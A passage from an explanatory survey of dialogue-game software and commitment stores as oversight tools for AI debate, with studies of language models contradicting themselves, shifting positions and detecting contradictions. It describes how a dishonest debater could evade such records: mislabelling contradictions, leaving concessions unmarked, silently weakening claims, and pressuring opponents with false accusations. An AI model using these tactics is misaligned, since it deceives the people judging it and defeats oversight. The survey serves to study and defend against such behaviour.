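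Rewriting the games exposed gaps in them. For example, PPD₀ has private stores for dark-side commitments but no rule for putting anything into them at the start. Wells and Reed also had to choose between interpretations. Their version of Hamblin's game adds each statement to both players' stores, whereas on Walton's account it goes only into the speaker's.

This is their effect rule for conceding in PPD₀, shortened to leave out concessions that answer a direct request:

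```
{Concede, {p},
  { if { inspect(!in, {p}, Concessions, Speaker)
       & inspect(in, {p}, Assertions, Listener) }
    then { store(add, {p}, Concessions, Speaker) } } };
```

Here p is any statement, and "!in" means "not in". If the listener has asserted p and the speaker hasn't yet conceded it, the rule adds p to the speaker's concessions. At turn 5 of the bridge debate, A concedes that the load tests left out heavy lorries (G). B has asserted G and A hadn't conceded it before, so the rule adds G to A's concessions. The same happens with L, the statement that heavy lorries use the bridge.

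The resolution rule, put into plainer pseudocode, is as follows:

```
Resolve(p, q):
  if the listener has conceded p and has also conceded q,
  then the listener's next move must retract p or retract q
```

At turn 7, A gives C as its reason for reopening the bridge. Under a separate rule, a speaker's reasons count as concessions as well as assertions, so A's concessions now include G, L and C. The resolution rule takes only two statements, so B can't use it on all three and still has to get A to concede not-C first.

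More seriously, the rule doesn't require p and q to conflict. B could apply it to G and L, which are both true and compatible, and A would have to retract one of them. A dishonest debater could use this to make an honest opponent give up one true statement after another.

DGDL allows a rule to call an outside program, so a designer could add a consistency test as a further condition, but someone would have to supply that test. Wells and Reed's versions of DC and related games likewise don't specify how software should recognise an immediate consequence.

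### The engine and Arvina

The Dialogue Game Execution Platform (DGEP) runs games written in DGDL. Lawrence, Snaith and colleagues explain in *Debating Technology for Dialogical Argument* (2017) that it keeps a list of each player's legal moves. When a player selects a move, DGEP updates the commitment stores and the lists of legal moves. It treats people and software agents the same way.

*The Dialogue Game Execution Platform (DGEP)*, a set of 2015 notes for programmers from the Centre for Argument Technology (ARG-tech) at the University of Dundee, lists nine games that DGEP could run, including DC, PPD, RPD and Prakken's game. In the notes' example, a user chooses to disagree with the claim "Britain should disarm" and types a reason. The engine records a conflict between the reason and the claim because the user chose a move that expresses disagreement. It would record the same conflict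 if the reason supported disarmament.

Arvina is a web interface to the engine. *Mixed initiative argument in public deliberation*, by Snaith, Lawrence and Reed, describes an early version that ran on Google Wave, a short-lived collaboration service. Its example was a dispute over a 137-mile power line in Scotland. Software agents represented six people who had commented on the plan, including a government minister and the head of a walkers' association. The agents' opinions came from published texts, broken down by hand into claims and reasons. Users could ask an agent whether it agreed with a point, or why, and could type their own reasons.

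Later versions let users choose among games written in DGDL. *A System for Dispute Mediation*, by Janier, Snaith and colleagues, describes one of these, a mediation game with more than two players. AI debate would also need a game with more than two players if the judge could question the debaters.

The engine follows the rules in the DGDL file, so it checks a store for conflicts only when a rule requires it. A related program, TOAST, can work out which arguments survive the objections to them, once someone has marked which statements conflict. The published accounts of Arvina demonstrate it on examples such as the power line and a public hearing about a new road. These demonstrations don't show whether its users argue more consistently or notice more contradictions.

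### Which tools are still maintained?

There is little sign that anyone was still developing these tools in 2026. As of July 2026, the language's download page, ARG-tech's *The Dialogue Game Description Language (DGDL)*, had not been updated since September 2021. The interface's page, ARG-tech's *Arvina*, dates from the same month and still describes the interface as a beta prototype. The language also has a public code repository, Open Argumentation Platform's *The Dialogue Game Description Language (DGDL)*.

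Anyone who wants commitment stores for AI debate will probably have to write new software, perhaps reusing the DGDL game descriptions. The Pleadings Game, DiaLaw and the DE program were research prototypes, and it is unclear whether working copies survive. Software with an old web page may still be maintained.

### The problem of entering moves by hand

None of these programs had to work out what a sentence in ordinary English committed the speaker to. This matters for AI debate because menus rule out many of the tactics that dishonest debaters used in OpenAI's experiments. If C is on the menu, A can assert it or not, but can't assert a vaguer version of it. A also can't switch between two meanings of "every vehicle" if the menu gives each meaning its own entry.

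These problems return with typed text. Suppose A types that the tests covered every vehicle that *regularly* uses the bridge. A program that doesn't interpret the text can store this as a new statement, but can't determine whether it repeats C, weakens C or contradicts an earlier concession. A reply such as "fair enough, but those lorries are rare" is even harder to handle, because someone has to decide whether A has conceded L.

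DE's developers ran into a small version of this problem in one test, when an agent encountered four statements that weren't in its knowledge base. Each time, it could only ask whether its opponent still held their main claim. The developers thought the program might need a better response if users could enter their own statements.

People can do this work by hand, but it is slow. Lawrence and colleagues cite a consultation about a road in North Carolina that lasted from 1995 to 2010. Such a consultation involves several meetings, each with a transcript of up to 15,000 words, and officials must search them all for arguments. Researchers could annotate a few AI debates by hand, but not the large numbers needed for training.

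Having the debaters label their own moves, as users of Arvina do, would take less work, but someone else would have to check the labels. A dishonest debater could present a contradiction as a clarification or leave a concession unmarked. Developers can now try using a language model to do the checking.

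## What happened when language models argued under formal dialogue rules?

Language models can read moves from ordinary sentences, which older dialogue software couldn't do. Dialogue games may also help language models by giving them rules to follow over a long conversation. Snaith and Wells (2024), in *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, described early work on combining the two. Researchers have since run whole debates this way. In one system, PERSUASIO, language models argue, label the moves and keep the commitment stores.

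### How PERSUASIO keeps a store

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) based their dialogue game, PERSUASIO, on the rules in Prakken's 2006 review and describe it in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. The two speakers can be people or language models. The first opens with a one-sentence claim, the second must disagree with it, and they then take turns of up to five sentences each. The game has six moves: *claim*, *why*, *since* (which gives reasons), *concede*, *retract* and *question* (which asks for an opinion or information without challenging anything).

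After each turn, a language model gives every sentence exactly one of these labels. Its input also includes the two previous turns, because some labels depend on them. A sentence that gives a reason counts as *since* if it answers a challenge, and as *claim* otherwise. Separate calls to the model then update the speaker's store.

| Label | What the program asks the model | What happens if the answer is yes |
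|---|---|---|
| *claim* or *since* | Does the speaker's store already contain this statement or a similar one? | The program discards the statement; otherwise it adds it |
| *concede* | Does the sentence accept one of the opponent's commitments? | The program adds that commitment to the speaker's store |
| *concede* | Does it accept the opponent's opening claim? | The speaker loses |
| *retract* | Does the sentence withdraw any of the speaker's commitments, and if so which? | The program removes them |
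| *retract* | Does it withdraw the speaker's opening claim? | The speaker loses |

If neither speaker gives way, the debate ends in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part. A debating model judges its own sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judges the human speakers' sentences.

None of these calls checks for contradictions. Robinson and colleagues write that commitments "enforce dialogical consistency", and they do prompt the debating models to stay coherent with what they have said. But the only test a new claim has to pass is for repetition.

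In the bridge debate, A's store before turn 7 contains R, P, G and L. When A says that the load tests covered every vehicle that uses the bridge (C), the program checks whether the store already has a similar statement. It finds none, so it adds C alongside the two concessions that rule C out, and the debate continues. B can complain about this in its next turn, but PERSUASIO has no resolution demand, so A doesn't have to choose between the statements.

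The repetition test could also hide a change of position. Suppose A has claimed C and later says that the tests covered every vehicle that *regularly* uses the bridge. If the model rates the two claims as similar, the program discards the new one. A judge who relied on the store would see only the stronger claim and wouldn't know that A had weakened it.

Robinson and colleagues also describe this test as checking whether the store already entails the new statement, but the question in their prompt is about similarity, which is different. For example, G and L together entail that C is false, although neither resembles that statement. A program that could reliably test for entailment could also test for contradiction, by checking whether the store entails the negation of the speaker's new statement.

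### How accurate were the labels?

Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 sentences that people had labelled by hand, ten for each move. They measured performance with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses examples of a move or applies its label wrongly. Averaged over the six moves, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.62, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. The models labelled about two sentences in three correctly. If errors are independent, a model would label every sentence in a five-sentence turn correctly only about one time in eight.

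Many of the errors didn't affect the stores, because the models confused *why* with *question* and neither move changes a store. When Robinson and colleagues left out both moves, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.74 and 0.76, so it still made a good number of mistakes on the four moves that do change a store. The test covered only the labels, so it doesn't show how often later calls gave wrong answers about whether two statements were similar or what a speaker had withdrawn.

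The three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably label more accurately. But some mistakes come from the labelling rules. If A says "fair enough, but those lorries are rare", the sentence both concedes a point and makes a new claim, but the model has to pick one label. If it picks *claim*, A's concession never reaches the store. Another rule labels sentences containing the word "why" as challenges. Taken literally, it would treat "that is why the bridge is safe" as a challenge, and a challenge commits the speaker to nothing.

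### Two rankings of the same debaters

The experiment consisted of 192 debates about how far the UK government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other in 144, people debated models in 36, and people debated each other in 12. The people were 13 computer science students, who argued for their assigned political side.

The other nine debaters were versions of GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model appeared in three forms:

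- alone, writing its reply in one step;
- as a pipeline, in which separate calls to the model draft possible replies and pick the most persuasive;
- as the same pipeline with examples retrieved from a database of political arguments.

Robinson and colleagues ranked these 22 debaters in two ways. The formal ranking uses the debate results, counting a draw as half a win for each side. For the crowd's ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts from different debates and said which of two speakers was more persuasive, giving 9,702 judgements in all.

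Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

The nine model versions took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first. The text of the paper counts six humans in the formal top ten, but its table shows five, in places 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Some debaters moved a long way:

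| Debater | Crowd's ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pipeline with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, pipeline with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

The two rankings order 38% of all pairs of debaters differently. For two unrelated rankings, that figure would be roughly half, so there is some agreement, but not much. Robinson and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't test whether the agreement is greater than chance. Mistral Medium's second place is particularly uncertain, because it never debated a person.

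### What the rankings measure

The formal ranking is weak evidence for Robinson and colleagues' conclusion that language models sound more persuasive than their logic justifies, though the conclusion may be true. A debater loses only by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own, so one that did neither could do no worse than draw, even if it contradicted itself in every turn. Prakken's 2005 game also includes a way to determine which player is ahead from the attacks that remain unanswered, but PERSUASIO doesn't use this to pick a winner.

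The formal ranking therefore depends partly on how willing each debater is to concede. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn, and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator. The models also judged their own defeats, whereas GPT-4o judged the students', so a student could in principle have lost because GPT-4o mistook a polite phrase for a concession.

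The instructions discouraged conceding and retracting. The pipeline call that chooses the reply gets a list of moves ranked by persuasiveness, with *concede* and *retract* at the bottom. But the pipeline also drafts three concessions in response to every claim by the opponent, using phrases such as "I accept", so it always has some to choose from. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger. The pipeline without retrieval raised Grok 3 from 12th to 3rd in the formal ranking, but lowered GPT-4o from 4th to 11th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 8th.

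The crowd's ranking has a different problem, which is that each excerpt was only four turns long, in debates that could last 40. An excerpt would often not include both a contradiction and the concession it conflicted with, and it never could if they were more than three turns apart. The short bridge debate has four possible excerpts, and only the last includes both A's concessions at turn 5 and its claim of C at turn 7.

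The readers also saw only the text of the debates, without the commitment stores, and judged who was more persuasive rather than who was right. Individual readers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their combined ranking was much steadier and changed little between men and women or between left-leaning and centrist readers. The ranking is fairly good evidence that people found the models' short passages persuasive, but it can't show whether they would have noticed an inconsistency or whether a store would have helped.

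### GPT-4 Turbo under the DE rules

De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave a language model the rules of DE, the educational debating system that Yuan helped to develop. The preprint, de Wynter and Yuan (2025), reports 51 debates. In 28 of them, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which had a version of the DE rules in its prompt. In another 10, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining 13 were between two models that both had the rules.

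De Wynter and Yuan had to change the rules before the main experiment. In early tests the model challenged people too often, sometimes questioning every statement they made, so the new rules limited its questions. The original rules also didn't handle concession adequately, a weakness that had already shown up when usability experts tried the DE program. The new rules require the model to say "I concede" if it runs out of arguments or can't refute the other side.

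Unlike the DE program, the prompt has no commitment store. GPT-4 Turbo received the earlier turns, along with its own notes on both sides' positions and strategies. It had to find any contradiction itself or wait for the other side to mention it. In the prompt's example, a user objects "you said… but now you are saying…", and the model must then pick one of its two statements. If the user has contradicted themselves, the model must ask them to pick.

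Accusing someone of inconsistency can also be a way to pressure them. One participant felt that the model was trying to make them contradict themselves, or at least believe that they had. Six others described similar pressure, and one of them said the model had "tried to bully me". A commitment store would have let these participants check what they had actually said. A judge could also use one to reject a false accusation against an honest debater.

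People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates against the model with DE rules, and in 1 of the 10 against ChatGPT. Only 11% of those who debated the model with DE rules said their position had changed, which suggests that most of the people who conceded still held their original view. Some may have conceded because they were tired of debating.

The figure for ChatGPT was 3%, which is puzzling because one person out of ten would be 10%. The preprint also gives two figures, 44% and 29%, for how often annotators thought the person had beaten the model with DE rules. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because GPT-4 Turbo was also prompted to persuade the user and keep track of the user's strategy, while ChatGPT was only asked to help someone practise debating.

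De Wynter and Yuan then turned the transcripts into audio and played them to 15 listeners in three groups. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved said a debate had changed their view 62% of the time. The figure was about 34% for those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and about 35% for those who knew which speakers were AIs.

### Could models recognise inconsistent reasons?

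De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether language models could evaluate the arguments in these transcripts. Five professional annotators picked out the arguments in each turn and answered questions about them. One question was whether all, some or none of the reasons were consistent with each other and with the claim they supported. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a version of DeepSeek R1 then did the same task.

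The study measures agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement among the human annotators averaged 0.86 on the questions about arguments. On the consistency question, GPT-4o scored 0.61 and chose the same answer as the humans 81% of the time. Phi-3.5 scored 0 on the same question.

GPT-4o's 0.61 was also the highest score any model achieved on any question, matched only by its score on whether the reasons were relevant. The best score was 0.30 on whether a claim had any supporting reasons, which seems like an easier question. No model averaged more than about 0.3 across all questions. In the 2026 version, de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can't show that they understand deeper features of a debate, and give argument quality and the existence of supporting premises as examples. Consistency isn't among those examples, and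 the preprint suggests that it was one of the things the best model judged relatively well.

A commitment store would require the harder judgement of whether a claim is consistent with earlier turns. The annotators' question covered only the reasons in a single turn. In the bridge debate, A's claim at turn 7 is consistent with the rest of that turn but conflicts with two earlier concessions, so a model could score well on the annotators' question and still miss the conflict. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

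The models were not very consistent as judges either. De Wynter and Yuan added up the points each evaluator gave to each side's arguments and compared the totals with the evaluator's choice of winner. The totals matched the choice in 73% of cases for humans and 55% on average for models. The models also chose the second speaker, which was always an AI, as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans.

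### Keeping a record outside the debater

In PERSUASIO, each debating model updates its own store, so a dishonest debater could decide that a concession didn't count as one. Having a separate program keep the record would be safer. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) built such a program for simulated discussions.

They wanted to know why a language model changes its position during a discussion. A transcript alone may not show whether the model responded to evidence, copied the other speaker or drifted away from the role it was meant to play. For each new message, Belief Engine goes through five steps:

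1. A separate language model extracts the arguments.
2. The program gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and looks for an earlier one like it on the same side of the question.
3. It stores the argument with its strength, its side and its source. If the argument resembles an earlier one, the stronger of the two stays active and the other goes into an archive.
4. A fixed formula calculates the agent's stance from the active arguments.
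5. The debating model writes its reply from that stance, some of the stored arguments and the recent conversation.

The formula in step 4 is

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ), S = 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1.

Here pᵢ is +1 if argument i supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and sᵢ is the argument's strength. The weight γᵢ equals a for arguments the agent started with and u for those that came up later. Raising a makes an agent hold on to its original view more firmly, and raising u makes it respond more to new arguments. The stance S runs from −1 (completely opposed) to +1 (completely in favour).

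The debating model can't change S directly, so a researcher can trace every change in S to particular arguments. In one test, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini argued for compulsory voting against an opponent that kept supplying counterarguments. The agent's S started at about +0.93. After 15 rounds, it was +0.81 with u set to 0.2, and −0.49 with u set to 1.

The record doesn't detect contradictions, however. Take the bridge debate with a = 0.7 and u = 0.4, and give every argument a strength of 0.8:

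| What happens | A's stance on reopening the bridge |
|---|---|
| A starts with P: the bridge passed every load test | 0.22 |
| B argues that the tests left out lorries that use the bridge | 0.08 |
| A replies with C: the tests covered every vehicle that uses it | 0.22 |

C takes A's stance back to where it began. The engine treats C as one more argument for reopening the bridge. To avoid counting the same point twice, it compares C only with other arguments on the same side, so it never compares C with the argument C contradicts.

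Yang and colleagues also compared the engine with asking a model to reconsider its stance after each message. They ran 150 debates in which the two agents started at +0.75 and −0.75, and had another model score the stance expressed in each reply. By the end, agents using the engine were 0.53 apart on average. The gap was 1.12 for agents that were only told to reconsider, and 1.02 for agents that also had retrieved arguments. This shows that the engine brings agents closer together, but the comparison didn't measure whether they end up closer to the truth.

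Yang and colleagues used the formula to reconstruct how 2,495 people's opinions had changed in real discussions. Its typical error was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to +1, only slightly better than the 0.489 that came from assuming nobody had changed their mind. Many people's opinions didn't change at all, and some moved in the opposite direction to the arguments they had received.

The engine decides what stance a model should express, so it can't show what an unconstrained debater is doing. Overseers could instead keep the same kind of record while a debater writes freely, and compare the stance in its replies with the stance its arguments would justify. This might catch a silent position shift, such as A starting to argue only that the bridge is safe for cars and buses. It wouldn't catch the contradiction at turn 7, because A defends the same answer before and after it.

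*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system called CHAL, which uses another kind of record. Each agent has to list the strongest known arguments against its own position and rate how well it has answered them. Its opponent can then concentrate on the arguments the agent has answered only partly or not at all. An agent that has just lost an argument can't list it as fully answered until it has developed a proper defence.

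Under these rules, A would have to list the missing lorries as a weakness in its case for reopening the bridge. It could claim C as its answer and rate that answer as sufficient, but it would risk a penalty if C failed under questioning. Admitting that the answer was only partial would avoid the penalty, but it would also show B where to attack. A dishonest debater would therefore admit the weakness only if it expected the penalty to do it more harm than the attack.

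## How often do language models contradict themselves, and can software detect it?

Language models often change their answers. Most published rates count every change, including those the model acknowledges, so they overstate contradiction. A model that openly withdraws a statement and then says the opposite has kept its commitments consistent. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only some new information should change a model's position.

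Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

### Changes of answer

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, gave pairs of models 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Both models gave a verdict at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

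| Pair | Dilemmas on which they first disagreed | Dilemmas on which each changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 339 | Claude 282, GPT 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 470 | Claude 341, Gemini 333 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 464 | GPT 6, Gemini 412 |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen report these changes as shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, which gives rates from 0.6% to 41%. But that total includes dilemmas where the models agreed at once and had nothing to reconsider. When they disagreed, Claude changed its verdict 83% of the time against GPT-4.1, and Gemini did so 89% of the time. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in this format. However, earlier verdicts strongly influenced GPT-4.1 when the models responded in turn, so its low rates don't show that it generally resists changing its verdict.

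In these cases, each model changed its mind openly by stating a new verdict. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and sent it three messages in a row arguing for a wrong answer. After each message they asked the original question again, but kept this check out of the conversation history. By the third message, GPT-4o had abandoned 51% of its correct answers, GPT-4o-mini 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 97%.

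Tan and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, arguing for the right answer when a model had started with a wrong one. GPT-4o then corrected 85% of its mistakes and Llama 99%. Llama changed its answer almost every time in both tests, so a change provides very little evidence about which answer is right.

Models also change their answers without an opponent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates changes made to conform with other models from those made when a model reflects on its own answer. On mathematics questions, the rate of change was 29% for conformity and 47% for self-reflection in GPT-4o, and 47% and 80% in Qwen3-Plus. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate was higher for conformity (22%) than for self-reflection (8%). A debater may therefore change its position for reasons other than its opponent's argument.

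### Shifts that leave no contradiction

A model can also change an unstated choice while everything it says stays consistent. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, studied this with a guessing game. A model secretly picks one of ten items, such as numbers or animals, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so the question never appeared in the game itself.

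| Model | Numbers: turns on which the pick changed | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Things: turns on which the pick changed | Things: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |

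GPT-4o's pick changed at least once in every game, but its answers never contradicted each other. Reasoning made DeepSeek's answers much more consistent in the number game, even though its pick changed more often. A commitment store would have recorded the contradictions between answers, but not the hidden changes in the models' picks.

Luo and colleagues' formula defines the contradiction figures as the share of games *without* a violation, but they treat lower numbers as better in their discussion, and the table above follows the discussion. The samples also seem small, since 17 out of 21 games would give 81%.

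The game is unusual because the model never writes down its pick, so it has no record to refer to. Luo and colleagues found that the model's pick kept changing unless it was in the context. A debater's answer is in the transcript, so such drift is more likely in details it hasn't stated, such as whether "every vehicle" includes heavy lorries. Copies of a debater might disagree about such a detail without intending to deceive.

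Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, also separate what a model believes from how consistent it looks. They asked multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that a lack of knowledge couldn't be mistaken for inconsistency, and tested whether the model's belief stayed consistent as the input text grew longer. Larger models weren't reliably better. Further training on code and mathematics made beliefs more consistent but also increased logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together.

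Rewording a question can change a model's position. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, then asked the same questions in different words. They dropped every question on which any model gave inconsistent answers, which left 145.

Carro and colleagues then described a judge likely to disagree with the models' earlier views and let the models choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they switched much less when they knew nothing about the judge. This shift happens before the debate starts, so the debater's commitment store would contain only the position it adopted for the judge.

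### Broken facts in long stories

The clearest contradiction rates come from interactive fiction. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had six models narrate stories based on 100 film plots. Another model played a character who tried to change the story, for example by claiming to have already taken a key that was inside a locked room. A separate auditing model kept a list of established facts and compared each new passage with it. When a fact changed, the auditor marked the old version as no longer true but kept it on record. A story ended at the first confirmed conflict, or after 100 turns.

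The narrator broke an established fact in 40% of stories with GPT-5.2, the best model, and in 68% with Qwen3-235B. After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's stories were still free of conflicts, which here include breaking a plot rule or ignoring the player's action. If the risk of a conflict were the same on every turn, it would be about 4% per turn.

Ma and colleagues also tried a cooperative player with GPT-4o-mini as the narrator. The share of stories with a broken fact fell only from 60% to 56%, but the average story lasted 46 turns instead of 22, so broken facts were less than half as common per turn. Pressure from the player makes mistakes more frequent, although the narrator still made some without it.

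The auditor seems fairly reliable when it reports a conflict. Human experts reviewed 100 results and disputed four, all borderline cases in which something in the story had changed or a character had learned something. Three auditing models also found broken facts at similar rates (60%, 64% and 67%).

### Which rates apply to debaters with assigned sides?

The rates at which models openly changed their minds don't apply well to debate, because the models in those studies were free to change their answers, whereas a debater loses if it abandons its assigned answer. It might still concede smaller points, as A does when it admits that the load tests left out heavy lorries.

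Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned sides to the models. Ten models took part in 60 debates on policy questions, with three speeches each, and privately rated their chance of winning after every speech. The average rating rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although only one side could win. In 61.7% of debates, both sides' final ratings were above 75%. Even when models debated a copy of themselves and had been told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average rating rose to 57.1%.

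This suggests that assigned debaters who concede usually won't do so because they think they are losing. It doesn't measure contradiction, and a debater can be confident of winning without believing what it argues.

An assigned debater can also change its position while appearing to keep it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates in which each side had to defend one exact statement, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up making the same case in different words. This rule was a precaution, so the paper gives no rate for such shifts, but a consistency check would miss them.

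The story results are more relevant, because a narrator, like a debater, has to stay consistent while someone challenges what it has said. But a narrator has no side to defend and invents many small details, so its error rate could be higher or lower than a debater's. None of these studies counted contradictions by debaters with assigned sides.

### How software looks for a contradiction

Suppose that at turn 7 of the bridge debate A says, "They covered everything that crosses it." To test this against A's commitment store, software has to do four things:

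1. Extract the statements. A sentence may contain several, including some that it takes for granted. "Now that the tests have covered everything, why wait?" is a question, but it also commits A to a claim about the tests.
2. Resolve what the words refer to. "They" means the load tests, "it" means the bridge, and "everything" means every vehicle. The result is C, the claim that the load tests covered every vehicle that uses the bridge.
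3. Compare C with A's current commitments, leaving out any that A has openly withdrawn.
4. Decide whether they conflict.

An early mistake can make the later steps useless. If software records each statement in the store correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will record all three statements behind the bridge contradiction correctly only 73% of the time. PERSUASIO's models labelled only about two sentences in three correctly.

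### Detection from 2020 to 2026

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a collection of dialogues for training and testing contradiction detectors. Paid online workers continued existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. The researchers compared two ways of using small language models as detectors. One read the whole dialogue at once, while the other paired the last line with each of the speaker's earlier lines and reported the highest contradiction score.

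The whole-dialogue detector scored 97% on a test set with equal numbers of consistent and contradictory dialogues, against 93% for the pairwise one. But it had partly learned what contradictory last lines look like. When Nie and colleagues removed the lines that the last line contradicted, it wrongly reported a contradiction in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about a fifth for the pairwise detector. The pairwise detector was also more accurate on conversations between people and chatbots, at 85% against 70%.

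Those conversations also show that a balanced test can be misleading. Only 381 of the 8,933 lines in the original chats were contradictions. The pairwise detector found 74% of them, or about 283, but it also flagged about 900 lines that were fine, so only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Later models can make better use of the whole conversation. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) built a system that extracts claims from each turn, works out what they refer to and compares them with a growing store of earlier claims. They tested it on 250 dialogues that contained a contradiction and 250 that didn't. In the table, a hit is a contradiction the system found, and a false alarm is a consistent dialogue it flagged. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision figures.

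| What the model used to check for a contradiction | GPT-5: hits | GPT-5: false alarms | DeepSeek-V3: hits | DeepSeek-V3: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims and the store | 15% | 7% | 21% | 1% |
| Extracted claims and the full dialogue | 86% | 16% | 34% | 1% |
| Extracted claims, the store and the full dialogue | 86% | 14% | 61% | 7% |
| The full dialogue, with no extracted claims or store | 87% | 8% | 52% | 8% |

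GPT-5 did best when it read only the dialogue. DeepSeek-V3 found more contradictions when it had both the dialogue and the store. Stores may therefore help weaker models most, which matters for AI debate because the judge is meant to be weaker than the debaters.

The store alone did badly partly because extracting a statement can remove the context that makes it contradictory. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says in one statement that their brother lives out of town and in another that their brother lives in the city. Read alone, the two statements could be about different brothers, but the full conversation makes clear that there is only one.

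Their store keeps verified claims and opinions but drops factual claims that lack evidence. A commitment store would keep those too, because speakers are committed to what they assert whether or not anyone can verify it. The 15% figure may therefore underestimate what a real commitment store could do.

A good model may still detect contradictions in much longer records. Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, tested models on conversations of 369 to 689 turns. Each model had to decide whether a new message contradicted something its recipient had said earlier. This requires the same kind of comparison as detecting self-contradiction, though the two statements come from different speakers. Some messages seemed contradictory but weren't, for example because they openly acknowledged a change of mind.

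| What the model saw besides the new message | GPT-4o: hits | GPT-4o: false alarms on look-alikes | Claude: hits | Claude: false alarms on look-alikes | Gemini: hits | Gemini: false alarms on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 10% | 34% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Excerpts found by a search | 97% | 43% | 92% | 26% | 76% | 16% |
| The full conversation | 95% | 63% | 95% | 8% | 92% | 10% |
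| Only the turns relevant to the message | 100% | 58% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 13% |

Given the full conversation, Claude found 95% of contradictions and wrongly flagged 8% of look-alikes, which are statements that seem contradictory but aren't. GPT-4o found just as many contradictions but wrongly flagged 63% of look-alikes, so its detection rate alone would be misleading. When Claude saw only the relevant turns, it wrongly flagged half of the look-alikes. A bare list of commitments could cause the same problem, because two statements may seem to conflict until the reader sees what came between them.

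These results come from only 38 contradictions, and the test may be easier than real use. Two people checked the original 74 and at first agreed on only 36, and Panda later removed many of the doubtful ones. GPT-4o also identified 71% of the contradictory messages without seeing the conversation, so many could be recognized from their wording alone. Panda's company sells a product that checks messages in this way. In the test, it found 42% of contradictions and flagged 2% of look-alikes.

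Contradictions within ordinary documents can be harder to detect. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the documents that contradicted themselves, but also about 30% of those that didn't.

Small changes of wording are a problem even for a detector that processes the whole transcript. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for AI judges, includes contradictions made by changing a qualifier, so that "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". Both can be true, since the main cause may be one of several. A debater that makes this change has weakened its claim without necessarily contradicting itself. Flagging every such change will catch honest debaters who are only being more careful, but ignoring them all will miss changes of position that a debater doesn't acknowledge.

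### Eight false alarms from forty statements

Suppose a debater speaks ten times and makes four statements each time. Its store then contains 40 commitments, which form

40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.

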